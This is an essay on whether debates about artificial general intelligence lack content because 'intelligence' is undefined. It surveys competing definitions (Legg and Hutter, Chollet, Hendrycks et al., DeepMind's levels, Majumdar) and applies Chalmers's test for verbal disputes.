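# Meta-sophistry: are debates about artificial general intelligence empty because intelligence is never defined?

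## What does the charge of emptiness say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with human-level capabilities "across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills", according to Bengio (2024) in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most or all intellectual tasks. People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), observed that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. The charge of emptiness, which some critics draw from this kind of confusion, is that the whole argument is about nothing in particular because the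 people arguing have never settled what intelligence is.

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" came with a definition. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future wars, defines it as AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can reason with general knowledge and do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious. What mattered to Gubrud was that they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

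Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, and they wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, where he also finds fault with all three words of the phrase. He calls "intelligence" "a rather poorly defined term" and says that, outside some very abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea what it means. Goertzel, who spread the term, thus freely grants the critics' starting point.

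### Sophistry, and sophistry one level up

To call an argument sophistry is to say that it persuades people although it is unsound. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) gives this example: if milder punishments deter crime, the state should not execute people; milder punishments do not deter crime; therefore the state should execute people. Many listeners will accept this, but the conclusion does not follow, because the first premise covers only the case where milder punishments work. If they fail, executions might fail too. On the paper's account, the sophist also knows, or at least has reason to suspect, that the argument is bad.

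"Meta" extends the charge of sophistry from one side's argument to the debate as a whole. The word "meta-sophistry" has no settled use, but the complaint behind it is that optimists and sceptics about AGI both make persuasive arguments whose key words lack a fixed sense. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. It would be a worse fault than ordinary sophistry, because a listener can find the bad step in an argument only if its key words mean something, as "deter" and "execute" do in the argument about punishment.

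### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A debate has content only if its central terms have a settled meaning.
2. In debates about AGI, "intelligence" and "cognition" have no settled meaning.
3. Therefore, debates about AGI have no content.

A debate has content, in the sense used here, if one party asserts something that another denies and that could turn out to be true or false. The second premise includes "cognition" because people often explain AGI in terms of it, as Bengio does with "cognitive skills". Such an explanation helps only if the listener knows which skills are cognitive.

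The argument is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny (1) or (2). The argument also applies to sceptics' claims. If "AGI will arrive by 2030" is empty, then so is "AGI will never arrive". Nor can a sceptic use the charge to show that the enthusiasts are wrong, because an empty claim cannot be false.

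A critic might settle for the weaker conclusion that the debate is only immature. On this view, people who argue about AGI do make claims, but their terms are still too rough to settle much and can be expected to sharpen as the research goes on. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, compares the case to biology, where researchers have no crisp definition of "life" but still study viruses. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is more critical, arguing that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy when it was supposed to give researchers a shared goal. This too falls short of (3), because researchers can only be mired in a controversy they are actually having. Others think the terms are quite easy to clarify. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues hold that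 once one clears away certain confusions, it is straightforward to conclude that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist.

The two conclusions have very different practical consequences. If the debate is immature, people should do more work on its terms, but if it is empty, there is nothing to work on and they should talk about something else.

### Five things that "undefined" can mean

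The strength of the charge depends largely on what "undefined" means. The word can refer to at least five faults, some much more damaging than others.

The mildest version of the charge is that nobody has stated a definition of intelligence. Hardly anyone could define "furniture" in a way that includes a floor lamp and excludes a refrigerator, yet people buy it, insure it and pay others to move it without trouble. Intelligence is a little different, since scholars have published dozens of definitions but none that they all accept.

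A vague term has clear cases and borderline ones. The standard example is "tall". A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres is not, but for some heights in between, no fact settles the matter. "AGI" is plainly vague in this way. It is unclear how broad a broad spectrum of skills has to be, or whether a system qualifies if it matches people at nine tasks in ten. But a vague term still has clear cases, and a pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI.

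Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a word has two or more distinct meanings. An American and an Englishman may disagree about whether football players are allowed to carry the ball, and both may be right about the game they have in mind. An essay in The Hinternet describes a similar case in the dispute over AGI. Its author had argued that AGI is impossible, taking the term to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. After hearing from readers, the author conceded that AGI's defenders never mean this. They mean a system that could in principle *learn* any such task, so it need not already know Karakalpak (a language of Central Asia) to qualify. The original argument may have been a good one against the first idea, but it did not address the second. Equivocation is the mistake of shifting between senses of a word in this way within a single argument, so that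 the conclusion does not follow.

Some words stay in dispute even among people who know how everyone else uses them. Two sisters dividing their mother's estate may disagree about whether a fair division means equal shares or a larger share for the one who nursed her. A dictionary won't settle the disagreement, because "fair" both describes a division and praises it, so neither sister will give the word up to the other. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI carry "incompatible values and assumptions", and suggest that AGI may be one of these concepts. If they are right, trying to standardize the terminology would do little to settle the dispute.

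The last fault is that a word refers to nothing. Two people can agree on what "ghost" means and still argue about whether the ghost in the attic is a man or a woman. A better definition wouldn't help them, because there is no ghost. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a charge of this sort against general intelligence in a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute. Vallor challenged the coherence of the concept and urged scientists to remove it from research and policy, as they once did with phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and the aether (a medium that supposedly carried light). The claim has to be stronger than that no AGI exists yet, because people can argue sensibly about when a cure for Alzheimer's disease will come even though none exists. Vallor's objection is to the quality that an AGI is supposed to have.

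These distinctions affect the numbered argument. Premise (2) is easiest to defend if "no settled meaning" means only that there is no agreed definition, but premise (1) is then least plausible, as the case of furniture suggests. Premise (1) looks much more plausible if the phrase means something more serious, such as that a word changes its sense from speaker to speaker or picks out nothing at all. Premise (2) then needs much more evidence. A critic who establishes (2) in the mild sense and relies on (1) in the serious sense has equivocated on "settled meaning". The charge needs a single fault for which both premises hold.

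### Turing changes the question

The best-known ancestor of the charge is also the founding paper of the field, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" but declines to define its terms. He argues that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considers absurd. So he replaces it with a question that is "closely related" and expressed in "relatively unambiguous words".

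The replacement is a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and send typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He believed the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

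This sounds like the strongest form of the emptiness charge, but the rest of Turing's discussion fits the milder form at least as well. He expected the meaning of the words to settle, because by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He admits that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", and then spends much of the paper answering people who say that machines cannot think. It is also hard to see how his new question could be closely related to the old one if the old one had no meaning. Turing offers the game as a criterion rather than a definition. Success would count in the machine's favour, but he concedes that a machine might play badly and still do something that deserves the name of thinking, because it thinks so differently from a man.

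The new question did not end the argument. In October 2025 the Royal Society in London held a meeting for the paper's seventy-fifth anniversary, and Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* (2025), reports that the speakers were nearly unanimous that the test is pretty meaningless and always was. (Vallor said the same of AGI.) Their main reason, according to *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM, is that people are so easy to fool. In the 1960s ELIZA, a simple program that returned canned replies to key words, convinced some of its users that it understood them. But this is a different sense of "meaningless" from Turing's. He thought the old question was too unclear to discuss. The test is clear enough, but the speakers complained that passing it tells us little about intelligence. That complaint requires some idea of what intelligence is, apart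 from any test for it. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the meeting that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence", he presumably meant it as a true statement about intelligence.

### Togelius drops the word

Later critics have targeted particular arguments, as the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci did in 2009 when he complained that David Chalmers had left intelligence undefined. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, who recently wrote a short book with AGI as its title, criticizes the term itself. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) tries out definitions of AGI, finds that they fail, and concludes that it is "undefinable and unlikely to ever be a useful concept".

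Togelius says that no AGI can do everything, if "everything" means every possible problem, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows, roughly, that no method does better than all others across all possible problems. If an AGI is instead a system that is good at the kind of thinking people are good at, someone has to say whether that includes falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara. They also have to say how much training the system may have, how fast it must work and what it may cost.

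The best definition Togelius can find is economic. An AGI would do a large majority, say 90 per cent, of economically important tasks that involve no physical handling. It would need very little instruction and would compete with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality. Togelius rejects this definition too, because the list of important tasks keeps changing. Monks copied manuscripts by hand until the printing press took over the work, and desktop publishing later did the same to typesetting. Read literally, the definition implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times. One could freeze the list as it stood in January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else a year later. If the list instead included every task that will ever become important, nobody could tell whether a system qualified without waiting for decades.

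The frozen list deserves more credit than it gets. Togelius allows that it "sounds like a viable definition of something" and objects mainly that it is ephemeral. That limits how long the definition stays useful, but it doesn't stop it from being a definition. Statisticians revise the basket of goods they use to measure inflation from time to time, and no one concludes that inflation is undefinable. The survey does show that the available definitions are numerous, often awkward and, in Togelius's words, "surprisingly different from each other". Of the five faults, these are vagueness and ambiguity, and Togelius uses the words "vague" and "ambiguous" himself.

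Togelius's conclusion, that the term is lazy and misleading, is correspondingly milder than (3). It is lazy because speakers can use it without saying which capabilities they mean. It is misleading because one listener will picture autonomous robots and another a godlike being, when the speaker may only mean a language model that writes very good Python code. It also suggests that AGI is a single thing that arrives on a particular day. Togelius wants people to talk more about what AI can do and how it might change society, and asks them to replace "AGI" in their arguments with something more precise, even if the arguments become narrower. That request would be pointless if there were nothing more precise to say. Togelius notes that Legg, who suggested the term, also finds AGI very hard to define but is content to treat it as a spectrum or an aspiration. Togelius considers the difficulty a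 good reason to stop using the term.

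## Is it true that nobody has defined intelligence?

Many people have defined intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gathered them over the years. Some definitions list many mental faculties, while others are very short. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

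Legg and Hutter think many of the 71 definitions express the same idea in different words, which matters because a critic might reply that 71 definitions are no better than none. They find three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

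The definitions on the list disagree more than that suggests. One psychologist, V. A. C. Henmon, defines intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person already has. Another, H. Woodrow, calls it "the capacity to acquire capacity", which leaves out existing knowledge. In a longer paper of the same year, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter admit that views differ fundamentally on this point, illustrating it by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do far more. Two people who know all the same facts about both may still disagree about which is more intelligent. Definitions of machine intelligence differ on the same issue.

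### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* turns the pair's verbal definition into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and it keeps the coins if it guesses right. The agent's goal is simply to collect reward, so anyone who specifies an environment has also specified what counts as success in it. The agent's intelligence is then:

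Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means adding up the products for all environments that a program can describe and that respect the cap on reward. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

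The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and each further bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for applying this principle. A sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

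The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past scores higher, since it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Togelius's objection to any AGI that can do everything, which rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, doesn't apply to the formula. The theorem concerns performance averaged evenly over all possible problems, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives some problems more weight than others.

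Their weights are still open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. One reason for unease is that the weights fall so steeply. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another (about as much information as a dozen typed letters) counts for roughly 10^30 times less. Running a hospital ward would presumably take far more bits to describe than a coin game, so an agent could be hopeless at it and barely lower its score.

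Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter accept this and distinguish a definition from a test. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. One can still run a number of tests and treat a sequence that passes them as random for practical purposes. This seems a fair reply, since a definition can still be a definition even if nobody can apply it perfectly.

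### The reference-machine problem

A more serious difficulty is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language. If a language has a command for setting up a chessboard, a description of chess will be shorter in that language than in one without it. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires choosing a "reference machine", an idealized general-purpose computer that fixes the language.

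A small example shows how much this choice can affect the result. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two, so its intelligence is 0.5. A generalist gets 0.6 in all three, so its intelligence is 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, slightly higher than the specialist's.

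In another language, the same three environments take 1, 3 and 4 bits to describe. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.4125, so the specialist is now ahead. The agents and environments are the same, and the ranking changed only because two of the descriptions became one bit longer.

Switching reference machines can add only a limited number of bits to a description, because one machine can run a translation program for the other. For many purposes this makes the choice harmless, since fifty extra bits hardly matter in a description of a million. But in Legg and Hutter's formula each extra bit halves a weight, so even a small fixed difference can change how agents rank. They concede this, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines are simple.

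Eight years later, Hutter helped show how bad the problem can get. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the rule but never rewards it again once it breaks the rule. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight. On that machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent could. Conversely, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the best possible score on its own reference machine but scores close to zero on another, where most of the weight goes to an environment that punishes its first move. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

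These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Unlike the choice between metres and feet, the choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The formula is still meaningful, because anyone who names a reference machine has a definite quantity, and two people who name different ones can see exactly where they differ.

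### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet gives credit for something else. A system can become very good at a task because its designers built the answers in, or because it practised millions of times, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts neither as intelligence. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the task departed from its practice. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

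I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that one places on reaching that level. C is a course of practice that brings the system up to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability that the system goes through that course. The sign Σ again means adding up, this time over all such courses. The other three symbols do most of the work:

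- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before it began to practise.
- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it received during practice.
- GD stands for generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the system still lacks if it has only its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits its practice.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A learner that had stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works on all later ones, the generalization difficulty is zero, and the learner gets no credit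 for learning the task.

Suppose two systems go through the same practice and reach the same skill. Both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.6 for each. The first absorbs each lesson at once, so its experience is only 0.2. The second needs lessons repeated and accumulates 0.5. Dividing generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the first system and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for the second, before multiplying by value and skill. On Chollet's definition, the first is twice as intelligent at this task, though a test at the end of training would show no difference between them.

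Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's are both clear, but they can rate the same machine very differently. The contrast is sharpest for a machine that consists only of a giant table of answers prepared in advance. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it does well in a wide range of environments. The machine could therefore score very high on their formula. It would score almost nothing on Chollet's, because it had its answers from the start and learned nothing.

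Chollet's measure also requires someone to choose which tasks to include in the average and how much each is worth, and Chollet calls the value of a task subjective. To measure humanlike intelligence, one would place high value on tasks that matter to people and none on the rest. The formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly, and the result again depends on the choice of reference machine. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers both definitions highly subjective for this reason. Bennett objects that they treat intelligence as a property of software alone, when success also depends on the body or hardware that runs the software, and on the surroundings. Bennett prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

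*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. Chollet would probably not object, since *On the Measure of Intelligence* says that many definitions may be valid and that its own is not meant to win broad consensus. That definition is meant to guide research and support new tests, such as the ARC puzzles, which Chollet introduced in the same paper and has since revised.

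### The well-educated adult

Neither formula says how much intelligence would make a machine an AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a threshold: an AGI is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, which they take from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. In October 2025 they published these scores for two of OpenAI's models:

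| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

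The right-hand column shows results from 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but, most strikingly, zero for long-term memory storage, which covers such things as recalling the gist of a story after a delay or remembering a person's preferences from one occasion to the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to "prioritize breadth". Other weights would give quite different totals. If long-term memory storage counted for nothing and the other nine domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 63 per cent. If storage counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score about 32 per cent. Its score of 57 per cent therefore measures how close it was to AGI only relative to the chosen weights. Two results do not depend on the exact weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead.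 And as long as every domain counts for something, a system gets 100 per cent only if it has full marks in all ten.

The choice of domains and tests matters more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a rival list of cognitive abilities, argues that existing measures, including this one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The lack of comparisons is a problem for a definition that uses a person as its standard. A well-educated adult who has forgotten calculus or has a poor memory for voices may also score below 100 per cent.

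Even so, the paper is good evidence that a shared definition is within reach. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. Marcus is a well-known sceptic about current AI systems, yet he accepted the same threshold as people who are much more impressed by them. The paper's approach is also less novel than it may look to AI researchers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that they have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, which does define it.

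### Definitions by work done

OpenAI's charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others have also proposed economic tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months.

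Economic definitions have the advantage that people outside AI research care whether a system meets them. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly decline to measure economic value. They say their subject is human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so a system could in principle pass their tests and still be of little use to an employer. But the charter's wording is looser than it sounds. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Togelius's complaint that the list of important tasks keeps changing applies here too.

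Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which is modelled on the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It separates performance and generality, which the phrase "human-level" conflates. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" (as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*), meaning how the system compares with people at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

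*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the resulting scale. The first level is "Emerging". A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso because it can only play Go. The AI systems of about 2024 were Emerging AGI on this scale.

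There are five levels of performance (depth) but only two of generality (breadth), "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize this and propose five levels of generality as well, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism seems right, because a system that has mastered a third of what people do is much more general than AlphaGo, and a scale for general intelligence should reflect that.

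### Values in the definitions

In their taxonomy of AGI definitions, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace many of these differences to value judgements. One is how much weight to give economic value. OpenAI's definition emphasises paid work, while the DeepMind researchers also want to count things that people value for other reasons. Another is whether to include physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* leaves them out, but Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A third is whether a machine must work as a human mind does or only produce the same results. DeepMind's researchers consider only results, so they do not require an AGI to be conscious.

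Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an action intelligent partly expresses approval of it. They find values even in definitions meant only to provide a common language. For example, *Levels of AGI* calls for a clear, testable definition but also requires that it include valuable tasks that are harder to test.

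This is a persuasive account of why people choose different definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions are unclear. Any official poverty line depends on a judgement about what a decent life requires, and governments argue about where to draw it. Once they have drawn it, statisticians can count the households below it. Similarly, someone who thinks *Levels of AGI* should have included coffee-making can still work out which level a system has reached.

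### The case against one-sentence definitions

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) makes a more technical attack, arguing that the usual one-sentence definitions fail in principle, whatever engineers build.

Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition because people differ too much in ability, education and access to tools for there to be one human level. People also aren't general in any strict sense, since their abilities are adapted to a rather narrow range of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" fails because some problems are provably beyond every computer, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If the definition is restricted to problems that a computer can solve, all its content comes from that restriction. "Able to learn anything" faces the same objection from the No Free Lunch theorem as Togelius's "everything".

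The first of these arguments is weaker than the other two. "Human-level" is vague because people vary, but one can pick a particular standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult, and DeepMind's researchers use percentiles. The fact that people are not strictly general matters only if one demands strict generality of machines.

Majumdar does go on to define AGI, though the definition is much longer. One must first specify a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. A system is an AGI relative to those choices if it satisfies nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires the system to have at least a certain probability, say 95 per cent, of performing adequately on a randomly drawn task. Others require it to learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, cope with small changes and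 judge its own chances of success accurately.

It follows that a system can be an AGI relative to one mix of tasks and not relative to another. Majumdar adds that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can make a system lose its status, but the proof does not support that claim. It increases the probability of a task that the system fails, and it covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 2 per cent, up to 3 per cent of the probability can move from any tasks to any others and the system will still meet the condition.

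Majumdar says that everyday claims that a system is an AGI, made without specifying tasks or resources, are "not false but undefined". This is close to the second premise of the emptiness charge. It may be right, but this kind of gap is familiar. "She is a fast runner" leaves out the distance and the competition, and a listener who needs to know can ask. The other definitions have similar gaps. Legg and Hutter need a reference machine to weight their environments, Chollet needs a set of tasks and a value for each, and OpenAI leaves the weighting to the market. Each definition requires a choice of which tasks count and for how much, which the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine.

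### Restating the premise

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that these definitions, unlike thermometers, do not all measure the same underlying quality. The paper sorts definitions by what each counts as an achievement and finds five families that measure something, along with a position that gives no yes-or-no verdict. It compares three of the best-known proposals (DeepMind's levels, Chollet's measure, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues) and concludes that they are three different quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity".

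Aguilera Briones then tests one claim against each family of definitions. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance support it, while those based on levels of capability, on psychological tests and on efficient learning do not. Economic definitions leave it open until there is evidence of machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts deserve caution. It is easier to believe that the definitions disagree, because the table of prepared answers already separates Legg and Hutter from Chollet without relying on recent evidence.

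The premise that "intelligence" has no settled meaning is therefore true only in a particular sense. It is false if it means that nobody has said what intelligence is, or that nobody has said so precisely. Leaving "cognition" aside for the moment, a version that fits the evidence would be:

Participants in debates about AGI have several fairly precise definitions of "intelligence" but have not agreed on which to use. The definitions measure different things, and the same system can count as intelligent under one but not another.

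Of the five faults that "undefined" can cover, this is mainly ambiguity, with some vagueness about thresholds and some disagreement about values. To conclude that the debate has no content, a critic therefore needs as a first premise that a debate is empty whenever its participants have not agreed on one definition, even if each of them could supply a clear one.

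## Do people who disagree about whether AGI is here disagree about facts?

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James tells a story about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man walks quickly around the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast, so the trunk stays between them. The people in the story argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. The man passes from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, so in one sense he does go round it. But he doesn't pass from its front to its right side to its back, so in another sense he doesn't. They all already agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been, so once James had separated the two senses, they had nothing left to argue about.

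In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) uses the story to explain verbal disputes, in which an apparent disagreement about the facts arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Other disputes are only partly verbal, because the parties use a word differently and also disagree about the world. People can also agree verbally, by accepting the same sentence but understanding it differently.

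Two people could have a verbal dispute about AGI even if neither can define it. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he grants Linnaeus's points that it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus need not disagree about any feature of any whale, and perhaps neither could define "fish".

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. If two people can't agree whether the animal on the trunk is a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over "the man went round a squirrel" may be factual. So to tell whether an argument over "AGI has arrived" is verbal, we need to know who is arguing and what else they believe.

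### Banning the word

Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, which he calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the banned word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were originally disagreeing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the parties disagree about more than a word, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one kind of exception.

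Suppose two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute was not only about the word. If two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, it is much harder to find anything about Pluto itself that they disagree on.

The second step needs some care, because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others too. Chalmers suggests a rough check for whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. If the parties came to agree about the new sentence, whether they agreed that it was true or that it was false, they should then agree about the old one. He also excludes sentences that matter only because they affect the choice of words. For example, two astronomers who disagree about whether to respect tradition might settle that question,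 and then agree on whether to call Pluto a planet, without learning anything about Pluto.

The exception is words so basic that nobody can state the question without them. Chalmers's examples include "ought" and "conscious". Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Chalmers thinks this can be a real disagreement, and calls it a bedrock dispute. He adds that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. Two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car, for example, are disagreeing about the word "car".

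For arguments about what something is, a variant of the method is to number the senses of the word. One philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question. If they agree about everything else to do with both, they disagree only about which one deserves the name "freedom", and Chalmers thinks little usually depends on that.

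Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gave similar advice in a 2008 essay called "Taboo Your Words", named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody hears anything, and neither disputes the other's claim.

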